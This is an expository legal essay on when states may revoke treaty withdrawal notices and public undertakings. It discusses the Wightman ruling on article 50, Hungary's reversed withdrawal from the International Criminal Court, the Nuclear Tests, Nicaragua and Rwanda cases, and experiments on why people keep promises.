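Under article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, a state that "decides to withdraw" must notify the European Council of "its intention". It then negotiates an exit agreement with the Union. The EU treaties stop applying to it when that agreement enters into force or, if there is none, two years after the notice, unless every member state agrees to a longer period. The article does not mention revocation, so the Court of Justice had to work out a rule from the treaties' wording, purpose and history.

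The Court of Justice began with the word "intention" in article 50. An intention is "by its nature, neither definitive nor irrevocable", it reasoned, so a state that has notified one can still change its mind. But the notice has a consequence under article 50 that doesn't depend on whether the state still intends to leave. Without an agreement or extension, the state is out after two years, even if its government stopped wanting to leave in the first month. The Court needed a rule that lets a change of mind stop the withdrawal, and the ordinary meaning of "intention" does not provide one.

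Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona, who advised the Court on the case, had compared the notice to a declaration in contract law, which its maker can usually retract until the other side accepts it. Vidmar replies that this describes an offer, and that a withdrawal notice is more like a resignation. Vidmar doubts that a labour court would let an employee who gave 30 days' notice retract it on the 29th day.

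English courts would agree with him, but the Indian Supreme Court would not. Its majority treated Judge Chandra's letter as only an announcement of his intention, much as the Court of Justice treated a notice under article 50. The same objection applies to both courts' reasoning.

Vidmar also examines how the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties uses the word "intention". Under article 18, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose until it has made clear its "intention" not to become a party. Here the word means a settled position with legal consequences, and Vidmar finds no place in the convention where it means something provisional.

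The Court's next argument relies less on a single word. Under article 50(1), a state decides to leave according to its own constitution and needs nobody else's approval. Since the article has no separate rule for revocation, the Court applied the same rule to a decision to stay. It added that giving notice does not suspend or alter a state's membership, so a state that revokes is only keeping a status it still has. However, the English rule on resignations shows that someone who can take a step alone cannot necessarily undo it alone, even while the old status continues.

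The Court therefore needed a further reason, and it relied on the principle that a state cannot be forced to leave the Union, since it cannot be forced to join. If notice could not be revoked, a state that had democratically changed its mind would still have to leave. The Court thought this inconsistent with the treaties' aim of an "ever closer union" among the peoples of Europe. It also noted that any departure affects the rights of citizens across the Union, such as their right to move freely.

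Vidmar accepts that the Union may not expel a state, but asks why a state that chose to give notice is being forced to leave when the notice period ends. The Court must answer that the state's present will counts for more than its will two years earlier. The democratic character of the later decision does not establish this, because the earlier decision was democratic too.

Vidmar offers a better reason, which is that a state giving notice under article 50 does not yet know the terms on which it will leave. He compares its position with that of Quebec. In a 1998 opinion, the Supreme Court of Canada said that a vote for secession would oblige the two sides to negotiate but would not guarantee any particular result. If a notice under article 50 were final, a country could not decide to stay after learning the terms of its departure. For example, Britain might have concluded during the talks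 that leaving would undermine the Good Friday Agreement, the 1998 peace settlement in Northern Ireland. Vidmar therefore finds the ruling much more persuasive as a rule about something close to secession than as a reading of an ordinary exit clause.

This is a good reason for letting EU members revoke freely, but it doesn't apply to every treaty. If there is no exit agreement to negotiate, a state knows from the start what it is choosing.

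The Court also drew on the history of article 50, which largely repeats a clause in a draft constitution for Europe. Some participants in the drafting proposed amendments to prevent abuse of the withdrawal procedure or make leaving harder, but the drafters rejected them to keep the decision to leave voluntary and unilateral. This history is stronger evidence about leaving than about revoking a notice to leave, though it suggests that the drafters knew about the risk of abuse and accepted it.

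Finally, the Court cited article 68 of the Vienna Convention, which lets a state revoke a withdrawal notice until it takes effect. Vidmar objects that the EU and some of its members are not parties to the convention. He also doubts that article 68 covers withdrawals under a treaty's own exit clause. That doubt is hard to sustain because article 68 applies to the instruments described in article 67, which include those withdrawing from a treaty "pursuant to the provisions of the treaty".

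His better objection is that the Court's first and last arguments conflict. If notifying an intention to withdraw is less than giving notice of withdrawal, article 68 does not apply to it, because that article concerns notices of withdrawal. The Court's reasoning would have been nearly as strong without the argument about "intention".

### Unanimous consent and the danger of a second notice

The Council of the European Union, where the member states' ministers meet, and the European Commission, the Union's executive, agreed that a state could revoke its notice. But they wanted revocation to require the unanimous consent of the European Council, because they saw two ways a state could misuse a power to revoke on its own.

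The first worry was that a state could revoke its notice and then give notice again. A state that gave notice on 1 March 2030 and had not obtained the exit terms it wanted by February 2032 could revoke on 20 February and send a new notice on 2 March, which would start another two years of negotiation. It could do the same in 2034, so the two-year limit would have no effect. Sweden had raised a similar worry about article 68 in the 1960s.

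The second tactic was to threaten during the talks to revoke the notice, so as to get better terms. This threat works only against members that would rather see the state leave, or that have spent so much preparing for its departure that a reversal would hurt them. A member that hopes the state will stay has no reason to offer concessions to prevent revocation.

The Advocate General also rejected a requirement of unanimous consent. Peers, a law professor at the University of Essex, explains the Advocate General's view that the possibility of abuse does not rule out a right to revoke, but does call for some way to prevent abuse. The Advocate General pointed to the members' duties of good faith and sincere cooperation and to a general principle of EU law against abusing rights. According to IISTL's *Advocate General comes out for unilateral right to revoke article 50 notice*, he allowed revocation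 only if it did not involve an abusive practice. He would also have ended the power to revoke once the two sides had formally concluded an exit agreement.

The Court's own reason for rejecting unanimity was that it would turn a state's sovereign right into one that others could refuse. A single refusal could then push the state out. The Court set these conditions instead:

- the state must decide to revoke in accordance with its own constitutional requirements;
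- it must notify the European Council in writing;
- the revocation must be unequivocal and unconditional, which means that it confirms the state's membership on unchanged terms and ends the withdrawal procedure;
- it must come before the exit agreement enters into force or, if there is no agreement, before the two-year period and any extension run out.

The Court gave states more time to revoke than the Advocate General would have, because they can still do so after concluding a withdrawal agreement, as long as it has not entered into force. The Court also did not include his ban on abusive practices among its conditions.

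The conditions deal with part of the second danger. A state cannot make its revocation depend on a better offer from the Union, and revoking does not improve its terms of membership. But a minister can still make the threat in a meeting, and the state can then send a letter that contains no conditions.

They do less about the first danger. The letter of 20 February 2032 can be clear and unconditional, and it ends the first withdrawal procedure. The Court described the purpose of revocation as confirming membership, and the Union could argue that a state planning to give notice again in eleven days does not have that purpose. But the Union would have to prove what the government was planning in February. The government could reply that it had sincerely decided to stay and that an election or a revolt in parliament had since changed its mind.

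Vidmar points out an imbalance that makes a second notice more tempting. A state needs every other member's agreement to extend the two years but nobody's agreement to revoke. If one member refuses an extension, the state can get a longer one by revoking and giving notice again. The Court called revocation "fundamentally different" from an extension, because a revoking state has decided to remain a member. This is true of a single revocation, but a revocation followed by a new notice has much the same effect as an extension.

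Even if judges found that a state had abused its power, they would have trouble finding a remedy. If they declared the revocation void, the state would turn out to have left the Union on 1 March 2032, perhaps months before the judgment. If they rejected the second notice, they would keep in the Union a state that wanted to leave, which article 50(1) does not allow. The most sensible remedy would be to accept the second notice but give the state little new time to negotiate, but article 50 sets the period at two years and makes no exception for a state that has already used it.

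Domestic politics is probably the best protection against a state revoking its notice only to give it again. The Advocate General thought that Britain, which had needed Parliament's authority to give notice, would also need it to revoke. A government that tried this would therefore have to persuade its parliament to stay and then, within days, to leave. Few governments could do that, and even fewer would want to defend it at the next election.

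People who prepare for a departure can still lose money if the notice is revoked. Suppose a bank moved its staff from London to Dublin in 2018 because Britain was leaving. If Britain had revoked its notice in early 2019, the bank would have paid for an unnecessary move. The Court did not weigh such losses, although they were the main reason some governments had opposed free revocation in the 1960s. Britain left in January 2020 without revoking its notice.

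### Hungary's notice to the International Criminal Court

Hungary did use a similar power in 2026, under a treaty with a much simpler exit clause. That treaty, the Rome Statute, set up the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and war crimes. Under article 127(1), a state withdraws by notifying the UN Secretary-General in writing. The withdrawal takes effect one year after the Secretary-General receives the notice, unless the notice gives a later date. The clause does not refer to an "intention" or require an exit agreement.

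The United Nations' *Hungary* (2025) dates the country's notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court to 2 June 2025, so Hungary was due to leave on 2 June 2026. A new government reversed the decision, and its resolutions appeared in the official gazette on 22 May 2026, according to XpatLoop's *New Gov't Reversing Hungary's Withdrawal from International Criminal Court* (2026). Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Hungarian Parliamentarians Vote to Support the International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Péter Magyar fast-tracked a bill to stop the withdrawal and that parliament passed it on 27 May by 133 votes to 37. Five members abstained, and the law came into force on 29 May, according to the law firm Schoenherr's *Hungary's ICC withdrawal officially reversed* (2026). The government notified the Secretary-General the same day, four days before the withdrawal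 would have taken effect.

The Secretary-General is the treaty's depositary, the official who receives the parties' formal notices and passes them on. His record of the revocation, the United Nations' *Hungary* (2026), is headed "Withdrawal of notification of withdrawal" and gives the date as 29 May. He cited article 127(1) when he announced Hungary's withdrawal, but no treaty article when he announced that Hungary had taken it back.

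The International Criminal Court accepted the reversal at once, welcoming Hungary's decision to withdraw its notice "with immediate effect" in a statement on 1 June, as The African Mirror's *Hungary reverses ICC exit, avoiding historic break with international court* (2026) reports. The Dutch treaty register, Verdragenbank's *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, lists Hungary as a party since July 2002 and gives no withdrawal date, so Hungary did not have to rejoin.

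Human Rights Watch's *Sahel countries withdrawal from ICC betrays victims* (2026) names Gambia as a member that took back its withdrawal notice before Hungary did, and the Dutch register lists Gambia as a party without a break. Burundi and the Philippines also gave notice, but they let the notice period run out and left.

### What the other parties' silence can prove

No other party appears to have objected to Hungary's revocation. That is equally consistent with a right to revoke unilaterally and with a rule requiring the other parties' consent, which Poland proposed and Waldock briefly adopted in the 1960s. Hungary could have stayed in the treaty under either rule, provided that the other parties were all content to keep it.

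There is good reason to think that other states were glad Hungary stayed in the International Criminal Court. The President of the Assembly of States Parties, the court's governing body, had publicly regretted Hungary's notice of withdrawal. States that shared this regret had no reason to protest when Hungary took the notice back, whether or not they thought they had a right to.

The depositary's record does not settle the matter either. In a 2015 note reproduced in the Dutch register, Canada wrote that the depositary's role is technical and administrative, and that the parties must decide legal questions for themselves. Canada wanted to make clear that it did not recognise Palestine as a state able to join the Rome Statute, even though the depositary had circulated Palestine's accession.

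Canada's note shows that parties to this treaty put their disagreements on record, so their silence about Hungary has some value as evidence. It would be stronger evidence if any of them had wanted Hungary to leave. They also had little to lose from the reversal, because one member's departure from a criminal court does not require the others to build customs posts or move their offices. The practice is therefore better evidence for treaties of this kind than for a trade agreement between two states.

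### The notices still pending

By late November 2026, seven more states had begun to leave the International Criminal Court, according to The Straits Times' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026). One of them is Nauru. The dates for the other six come from the Dutch register and, for Tajikistan, from the United Nations' *Tajikistan* (2026).

| State | Date of notice | Withdrawal takes effect |
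|---|---|---|
| Niger | 18 June 2026 | 18 June 2027 |
| Burkina Faso | 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2027 |
| Mali | 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2027 |
| Venezuela | 24 July 2026 | 24 July 2027 |
| Chad | 27 July 2026 | 27 July 2027 |
| Tajikistan | 20 November 2026 | 20 November 2027 |

If Hungary's case is a guide, each of these states can revoke its notice until the date in the last column. Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali have longer to do so than their speeches suggested, because they announced their exits in 2025 but the one-year notice period began only when the Secretary-General received their written notices in June 2026. The International Law Commission made the same distinction between public announcements and formal notices when it drafted the law of treaties.

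Venezuela announced in 2025 that it had decided to leave the International Criminal Court, and repeated this in July 2026 before depositing a formal notice on 24 July, according to Amnesty International's *Venezuela* (2026). Its foreign minister called the decision "irrevocable", according to The Straits Times' *Venezuela notifies UN of withdrawal from ICC, alleging ‘bias’*. The word probably has no legal effect, because Article 127(1) of the Rome Statute lets a state leave on a year's notice but does not provide for an irrevocable notice.

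The foreign minister's statement could perhaps count as a separate undertaking not to revoke. But it is hard to see who would hold Venezuela to it, since the other parties could release it from that duty and many would be glad to. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Venezuela did not treat the decision as final, and the following Monday it urged the government to reverse course, as JURIST's *UN fact-finding mission urges Venezuela to reverse ICC withdrawal* (2026) reports.

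Reversing Venezuela's withdrawal from the Rome Statute may take more than a letter. In December 2025 its national assembly voted to repeal the law that had ratified the statute, so a government that wanted to stay might first have to restore that law, much as Hungary's government had to repeal its decision to leave. Venezuela's current government may not want to stay, since the acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, has said that she does not believe in the International Criminal Court.

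The European Union made a similar appeal to Tajikistan in November, asking it to "reverse the withdrawal", according to Israel National News' *Trump's campaign against ICC gains Momentum as Tajikistan moves to leave* (2026). Governments that make such appeals assume that the state can revoke its notice. The appeals do not show that it could do so against other parties' wishes, because a government that asks another to stay has in effect already consented to the revocation.

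The United States would be less pleased by a reversal, since in July 2026 it began a campaign to persuade members to leave the International Criminal Court. The Times of Israel's *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* reports that the State Department told the Associated Press it would "welcome more announcements". Chad's foreign minister said that an American official had asked his country on 23 July to reconsider its membership, and Chad announced its departure four days later.

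But the United States is not a party to the Rome Statute, so it could not have blocked a revocation even under Waldock's consent rule, though a member that shared its aims could have. If Chad revoked its notice and such a member objected, the other parties would have to decide whether Chad needed anyone's consent to stay.

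## International rulings on public undertakings by states

States can take on duties by announcing them in public, without a treaty or anyone's agreement, and may later want to drop them. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, gave the best-known ruling on such announcements in the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), which concerned French nuclear weapons tests in the atmosphere over the South Pacific.

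### What France announced

In January 1973 Australia asked France for an assurance that the atmospheric tests would stop, but France did not give one. In May Australia asked the Court to declare further atmospheric tests unlawful and order France not to hold any. New Zealand brought a parallel case on the same day. France replied by letter that the Court plainly had no jurisdiction, and it did not attend the hearings. But during 1974 French officials began to say that the atmospheric tests were coming to an end.

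| Date (1974) | Speaker | Audience | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | President's office | The public; Australia received a copy | France could move to underground tests once the summer's series was over |
| 10 June | Embassy in Wellington | New Zealand's foreign ministry | The coming atmospheric tests would "in the normal course of events" be the last |
| 25 July | President | Press conference | This round of atmospheric tests would be the last |
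| 16 August | Defence minister | French television | The government had done its best to make the 1974 atmospheric tests the last |
| 25 September | Foreign minister | UN General Assembly | France had taken steps to test underground from the following year |
| 11 October | Defence minister | Press conference | There would be no atmospheric tests in 1975 |

At the October press conference, someone pointed out that the defence minister had not added "in the normal course of events", and he agreed. The Court concluded from this and from the president's statement in July that France was no longer relying on any exception those words might have implied.

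On 20 December 1974 the Court held that France had bound itself to conduct no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. In its view, a state takes on a legal duty when it publicly makes a declaration and intends to be bound by it. The state need not receive anything in return, and no other state has to accept the declaration or reply to it. The Court said that requiring a reply would contradict the "strictly unilateral nature" of the act. Spoken declarations can bind a state as well as written ones. The Court read the French statements as a whole and gave most weight to the president's, because a head of state's public statements count internationally as acts of the state.

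The ruling is close to Stair's view that a promise binds without acceptance, and it sets the cut-off for revocation at publication. The Court based the duty on good faith. It thought states have to be able to trust one another's declarations, and that France had to assume other governments might rely on what it said. It did not ask whether any had. France was bound even though it had nothing to abstain from until 1975, when its next tests would have taken place.

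The Court said little about when a state may reconsider an undertaking. It held only that France had not made its undertaking "in implicit reliance on an arbitrary power of reconsideration". A state might therefore still be able to reconsider if it had openly reserved the right to do so, or if it had a good reason. Kant made a similar allowance for a donor who expressly reserves his freedom to change his mind. The Court did not explain what would count as a good reason, and did not need to, because France was not trying to resume the tests.

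Because France was now bound by its promise, the Court decided that Australia's claim no longer had any object and ended the case. It did not rule on whether the tests had been lawful.

### Whether France meant to bind itself

The obvious objection is that France never intended to take on a legal duty. It had refused to give Australia an assurance, denied that the Court had jurisdiction, and maintained that its tests broke no rule of international law. Several of the statements also seem to describe the progress of a weapons programme. Ministers explained that France could now test underground, which is a reason it no longer needed atmospheric tests, not a promise to abstain from them. Even the president's remark that the round would be the last came while he was explaining that his ministers had known of the plan. Grotius would probably have put most of these statements in his first class,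 in which a speaker only reports what he now intends.

Australia took the same view. On 26 September its attorney-general, Lionel Murphy, told the Senate that the foreign minister's speech "falls far short of an undertaking" and that Australia still had no legal protection against further tests. The International Court of Justice said that it had to form its own view of what France meant and could not be bound by another state's reading. That is fair, but France had not told the Court that it intended to bind itself either.

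The ruling also fits poorly with the Court's own view that it should interpret statements restrictively when a state limits its own freedom of action. Read this way, the defence minister's statement that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975 covers only 1975.

Finding a binding promise was also convenient for the Court in *Nuclear Tests*, because it could then avoid the difficult question of whether atmospheric testing was illegal. *Word Made Law*, a journal article on the judgment, observes that the Court chose not to confront that question. Four judges argued in a joint dissent that Australia's claim had not lost its object, because they did not accept that Australia had wanted only an end to the tests (International Court of Justice, 1974). One of the four, Waldock, had drafted the rules on treaty withdrawal in the 1960s.

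The best defence of the Court is that other governments could judge the president's intentions only by his words. He said publicly, during a lawsuit about the tests, that they were about to end. If a reasonable government would have taken this as a commitment, his private intentions matter less, just as an English tribunal asks how an employee's words would have appeared to a reasonable employer. But this defence bases the duty on other states' expectations rather than on France's intention. The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) acknowledge in their preamble that in practice it is often difficult to tell which of the two produces the legal effect.

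In the Nuclear Tests case (Australia v. France, 1974), the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests, even though Australia had said publicly that it did not rely on that promise. Under Scanlon's Principle F, by contrast, France would have owed Australia nothing, because Australia never felt assured.

In other cases, states' doubts about a declaration have counted against treating it as binding. The Commission says the legal effect of a declaration depends partly on how other states react to it. It cites statements that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council made as nuclear powers in April 1995. States without nuclear weapons doubted that these statements were binding, and the Commission thought the content of the statements proved them right. It also advises "great caution" in interpreting declarations,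 particularly those with no specific addressee. Most of the French statements had no specific addressee, so a court that followed this advice might well decide *Nuclear Tests* differently.

### A promise to give six months' notice

States can also declare in advance that they accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes with any other state that has done the same. The United States made such a declaration in 1946. It was to last five years and then continue until six months after the United States gave notice to end it.

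On 6 April 1984 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, notified the UN Secretary-General that the declaration would no longer apply to disputes with Central American states. The change was to take effect immediately and last two years. Three days later Nicaragua sued the United States over military and paramilitary activities in and against its territory. If the six-month period applied, Shultz's letter could not take effect before October, and Nicaragua had sued in time.

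In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1984), the International Court of Justice held the United States to its promise to give six months' notice before ending its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. The United States had accepted jurisdiction and promised notice voluntarily, but other states could now rely on the notice period, so it could not drop that period when a lawsuit was imminent.

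The 1946 declaration mentioned notice only for termination, whereas Shultz's letter excluded one group of disputes and left the rest in place. The Court still applied the notice period to his letter. This result is sensible, because otherwise a state that expected to be sued could avoid the notice period by excluding disputes with the country about to sue it and calling the change a modification.

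The United States also relied on reciprocity. Nicaragua's declaration, which dated from 1929, set no notice period, and the United States argued that if Nicaragua could end its acceptance at once, it should be able to do the same. The Court called a right to end an indefinite declaration immediately "far from established". In its view, good faith seemed to require reasonable notice, as it does for leaving a treaty that has no clause on its duration, and three days would hardly be reasonable.

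The United States was therefore free to end its acceptance of jurisdiction, but only after a delay. Until then it remained fully bound, including towards the state it was trying to exclude. If Nicaragua had waited until November to sue, Shultz's letter could have barred the case.

### Rwanda's withdrawal

In 2013 Rwanda made a declaration allowing individuals and some non-governmental organisations to sue it directly before the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. Neither the declaration nor the protocol under which Rwanda made it set a notice period for withdrawal. Victoire Ingabire Umuhoza, an opposition leader whom Rwanda's Supreme Court had sentenced to 15 years in prison, sued in October 2014 (*Ingabire Victoire Umuhoza v. Republic of Rwanda*). The African Court scheduled a hearing for 4 March 2016. On 1 March Rwanda wrote that it had withdrawn its declaration and asked the Court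 to suspend all hearings involving Rwanda, including hers.

In June 2016 the Court held unanimously that Rwanda could withdraw its declaration. It reasoned that sovereign states are free to commit themselves and so "retain discretion to withdraw their commitments". The English rule on resignations shows that the freedom to make a commitment does not imply the freedom to withdraw it.

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights then limited Rwanda's discretion to withdraw its declaration. The declaration had given rights to individuals and groups, and a sudden withdrawal would cut those rights off, so Rwanda had to give notice. By nine votes to two, the judges set the notice period at one year, and the withdrawal took effect on 1 March 2017. An opinion attached to the ruling accepts the need for notice but attributes the one-year period to the majority, so the disagreement seems to have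 been about the length of the notice period.

The majority of the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights took the one-year rule from the American Convention on Human Rights and article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. This was slightly awkward, because it had just held that the Vienna Convention did not apply to Rwanda's declaration. The Court reworded that paragraph of the judgment in a later correction, the *Rectificatif de l'arrêt*. It has kept the one-year rule, and in a later case described it as its "settled position".

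Umuhoza's case did not depend on the notice period, because the judges agreed unanimously that a withdrawal could not affect a case already before them. The year's notice protected people who had not yet sued. *Individual Opinion of Judge Fatsah Ouguergouz* explains that an immediate withdrawal would have surprised people who were about to bring a case and left them with nowhere to take it.

Ouguergouz agreed with the result but thought the Court had not explained it well enough. He pointed out that declarations like the American one create rights and duties between states, each of which can make its own declaration. The people who benefited from Rwanda's declaration could not make one themselves. A state that loses access to a court can perhaps respond by withdrawing its own acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, but someone in Umuhoza's position does not have that option.

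### When a revocation is arbitrary

Ouguergouz also used the tenth of the International Law Commission's guiding principles, which deals with revocation. The Commission adopted the principles in 2006 after nine years of work on unilateral acts. According to the Commission's record of the topic, the UN General Assembly "took note" of them and commended their dissemination, so they are guidance for courts and governments rather than a treaty.

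Under Guiding Principle 10, a state cannot arbitrarily revoke a declaration that has created legal obligations for it. The International Law Commission took this from the sentence about reconsideration in *Nuclear Tests*, which it read as ruling out only arbitrary revocation. Its commentary gives three factors for deciding whether a revocation is arbitrary, and leaves the list open:

- **The declaration's own terms.** A state may revoke in circumstances that its declaration sets out. The American promise of six months' notice is a similar kind of term, since it left the United States free to leave but told others how long they could count on it. A state can reserve as much freedom as it likes in this way, although one that reserves a right to cancel at any moment may not have bound itself at all.
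- **Reliance.** Revocation is harder to justify if others have relied on the declaration in good faith. The Commission borrows a phrase from the *Nicaragua* judgment about people led "detrimentally to change position or suffer some prejudice". The last three words matter, because they can cover someone who has spent nothing but would still be worse off.
- **A fundamental change of circumstances.** The Commission applies the strict limits of article 62 of the Vienna Convention. The change must be one that nobody foresaw, it must affect something that was an essential basis for the state's consent, and it must radically transform what the state still has to do.

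The two cases that the Commission cites on the last factor, a change in circumstances, show how rarely it helps a state escape a commitment. In 1973 Iceland argued that changes in fishing had released it from an agreement to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes over its fishing limits. In 1997 Hungary relied on political and economic change, among other things, to end a treaty with Slovakia about dams on the Danube. The Court rejected both arguments. Someone who made a commitment because of a mistaken belief, like the father in Grotius's example who thought his son was dead, would have a stronger case for release.

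Suppose a state declares in 2030 that from 2035 it will stop diverting water from a river it shares with a neighbour downstream, but in 2032 it wants to revoke the declaration. If the declaration provided for a review after two years and a right to cancel, it probably can. Without such a term, revoking would be hard to defend if the neighbour has already built canals for the extra water. The case for revoking is much stronger if the neighbour has built nothing and an earthquake has destroyed the upstream state's only other reservoir. A rise in the price of water would probably not be enough to justify revoking.

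The principle also applies to declarations that are not yet due. The upstream state has to justify itself in 2032 just as it would in 2036, although the neighbour will probably have relied on the promise more by 2036.

The Commission did not explain how to weigh the factors, and the hardest case is one in which none of them supports or weighs against revocation. The declaration has no term on revocation, nobody has relied on it, nothing has changed, and the state simply regrets its promise. A state that revokes without any reason acts arbitrarily in the ordinary sense of the word, even if nobody has lost anything by relying on its promise. *Nuclear Tests* also counts against revocation, since the Court gave France no power to reconsider arbitrarily even though Australia had not relied on the French statements.

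Ouguergouz applied the principle to Rwanda's declaration, which had no term on withdrawal. There had been no fundamental change of circumstances, so that left only the prejudice to individuals and organisations to consider. He concluded that an immediate withdrawal would be arbitrary but that one with twelve months' notice would not. The Commission had excluded declarations made under a treaty from its principles, but his reasoning holds despite that exclusion, because losing access to a court harms people in the same way however they gained it.

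Notice does not always prevent the harm of revoking a commitment. People with a complaint against Rwanda could use the year's notice to bring it. But if France had announced in 1975 that it would resume atmospheric tests in 1976, the year would have been of little use to Australians, who wanted the tests to stop. On Scanlon's account, too, a warning would not have been enough. The African Court's solution therefore works well for promises of access or supply, which people can use before they end, but poorly for promises to abstain from something harmful.

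### Why a notice is easier to take back

Under the Vienna Convention and *Wightman*, a state can revoke a notice of withdrawal from a treaty for any reason or none until the notice takes effect. But a state needs a non-arbitrary reason to revoke a binding undertaking, and may also have to give notice.

When a state revokes an undertaking, the beneficiaries lose protection, whereas revoking a notice of withdrawal usually preserves the protection they already have. When Rwanda withdrew its declaration, for example, people with complaints against it lost their access to the African Court. If Rwanda had decided in August 2016 to keep the declaration after all, they would have kept that access, so there would have been little reason to make Rwanda wait a year or ask anyone's permission.

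Suppose a treaty lets a large state keep a military base in a smaller neighbour for fifty years unless the large state gives a year's notice. It gives notice, and the neighbour starts planning houses on the site, but six months later the large state revokes the notice and stays. The Vienna Convention allows this, although the neighbour loses the same things it would have lost if the large state had broken a promise to leave. If the large state had also publicly undertaken to leave, the neighbour could argue under Guiding Principle 10 that the reversal was arbitrary and that it had relied on the undertaking. The neighbour would therefore be wise to ask for a promise to leave as well as the formal notice.

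## Experiments and records on how people react to withdrawn commitments

A state or company that goes back on its word may never face a court. The people it made the promise to must then rely on its sense of obligation or on others to punish it. Researchers have studied both obligation and punishment through laboratory experiments, opinion surveys and records of companies' public targets, but most of this work concerns breach. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman (2015), in *The Common Sense of Contract Formation*, come closer to revocation because in three of their four studies they ask people whether they would back out while still free to.

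### When people feel bound

In the first study, 296 people recruited online imagined buying car insurance for $77 a month. They were all covered from the moment they signed and could cancel within three days at no cost. Half read that they were under contract with a right to cancel, and the other half that the contract would not take effect until the three days had passed. A day later, a rival advertised the same cover for $70.

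On a scale from 1 to 7, people who were already under contract rated their likelihood of switching at 3.9, compared with 4.5 for those whose contract had not yet started. They were also less inclined to call the rival for a quote (4.2 compared with 5.1). Both groups were equally free to leave, so the difference must come from the belief that the contract had begun. This gives some support to the idea that people start to feel committed when a contract takes effect, although both differences are less than one point.

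Another study followed a used-car sale through four stages. Judging by the reported statistics, just under 300 people took part, and each read about only one stage. The dealer offered refunds within three days of signing. Participants then learned that a competitor was selling an almost identical car for $14,750, $250 less than the buyer had offered.

| How far the sale had gone | Would switch, or were not sure | How wrong it would be not to buy from the first dealer (1–7) |
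|---|---|---|
| Buyer had left a message asking about the car | 88.3% | 1.5 |
| Buyer had e-mailed an offer | 80.8% | 2.0 |
| Dealer had accepted by phone | 60.8% | 2.1 |
| Buyer had signed and paid | 42.8% | 2.9 |

Willingness to switch fell most when the dealer accepted, which fits the rule that an offeror can revoke until the other side accepts. But it fell almost as much again when the buyer signed and paid, so acceptance was not the only step that mattered. The moral ratings hardly changed at acceptance, and even after payment they stayed below the middle of the scale. Many people were apparently reluctant to switch even though they did not consider it very wrong and the dealer's policy allowed it.

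The last stage combines signing, paying and the dealer's promise to clean the car, so it cannot show which of them mattered. A further study, with 101 people, isolated the effect of the seller's preparations. The buyer had told a private seller that he would pay $2,300 for a car if it was clean and drove reasonably well. In one version, the seller then took down his "For Sale" sign and had the car cleaned. In the other, he had cleaned it before advertising. When a similar car became available for $2,000, 70% of people in the first version would have cancelled, compared with 84% in the second.

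That difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. A second question gave a clearer result. People would switch at an average price of $2,063 if the seller had prepared for this particular buyer and $2,140 if he had not. Reliance therefore made people more loyal, but most would still have cancelled to save $300. They also knew what the seller had done, and a manufacturer that never hears about its customer's re-tooling would not feel even this much reluctance.

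In the remaining study, 100 people judged when a contract first existed in law, and earned 25 cents for each correct answer. In one story, a homeowner signs a builder's paperwork alone at night and phones the next morning to accept. The contract begins with the phone call, but only a third chose it. Most chose the signature, which nobody else had seen. They thought the law binds people to an acceptance they have written but not sent, which is the outcome Lord Newton worried about in *Countess of Dunmore*.

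Such beliefs vary with experience. In *From Promise to Form*, Hoffman (2016) ran experiments on a large, nationally representative sample. Younger people who had made more contracts online were more likely than older people to think that a contract can be formed online, that oral contracts are not legitimate and that the law is unforgiving of breach. The median age in the insurance study was 29, so an older group might have answered differently.

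All three studies of backing out concern deals that both sides wanted. Participants take the role of the person who might cancel, so the studies do not measure how the dealer would react. The choices are also imagined, and Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman acknowledge that people may make themselves look more moral or more savvy than they are.

### Keeping one's word and meeting expectations

People often keep promises that nobody can enforce. They may simply care about keeping their word, or they may feel guilty about disappointing someone who expects them to keep it. These motives are hard to separate because a promise usually raises expectations. The difference matters for revocation because an early warning frees a promisor only if those expectations are the sole reason to keep the promise.

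Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, switched partners to test whether people keep promises because they gave their word or because they don't want to disappoint the other person. In Jena, 192 students exchanged short messages in pairs before a computer chose one member of each pair to divide some money. That student could keep €14 and leave the partner nothing, or take €10 and give the partner a five-in-six chance of €12. Most students had promised in their messages to choose the second option.

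The computer then gave half of the deciders new partners. These deciders knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised their new partners. The partners did not know about the switch, so they had as much reason as before to expect generosity, but not because of anything these deciders had told them.

Among deciders who had made a promise, 73% were generous to the partner they had promised. Only 54% were generous to a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else, even though they thought the two kinds of partner had similar expectations. When the new partner had received no promise, the figure was 52%. Expectations created by someone else's promise therefore made almost no difference.

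This counts against reliance as the cut-off point, since people felt bound by their promises even though their partners had no chance to act on them. It favours an earlier point, either receipt or acceptance, but the experiment does not show which, because the partners wrote back, often with promises of their own. The promises were also conditional, since nobody knew when promising whether the computer would choose them. Most of those who promised and were then chosen kept their word.

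Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, instead kept each promisor with the same partner and randomly varied what the partner could expect. Their subjects were 280 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. After reading the promisor's message, the partner could stay in the game or leave, which gave each of them $2. If he stayed, both learned whether the promisor had a five-in-six or a one-in-six chance of being able to pay him. A promisor who could pay chose how much of $12 to give, and giving all of it cost her $4.

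Each promisor made this choice for both sets of odds. Those who had promised to pay gave an average of $7.08 when the partner had good reason to expect payment and $6.48 when he did not, a small but statistically significant difference. Among people who had sent no promise, the odds had no significant effect on the amount given.

On this evidence, people care about others' expectations, but mainly those they raised themselves. That fits Scanlon's view that a promisor owes the other person the assurance she has given, and it suggests that a promise can be revoked only until the other person believes it. That would usually happen soon after they receive it, though a sceptic would take longer. The experiment does not test the reliance rule, because every partner who stayed had given up the same $2 whatever the odds turned out to be.

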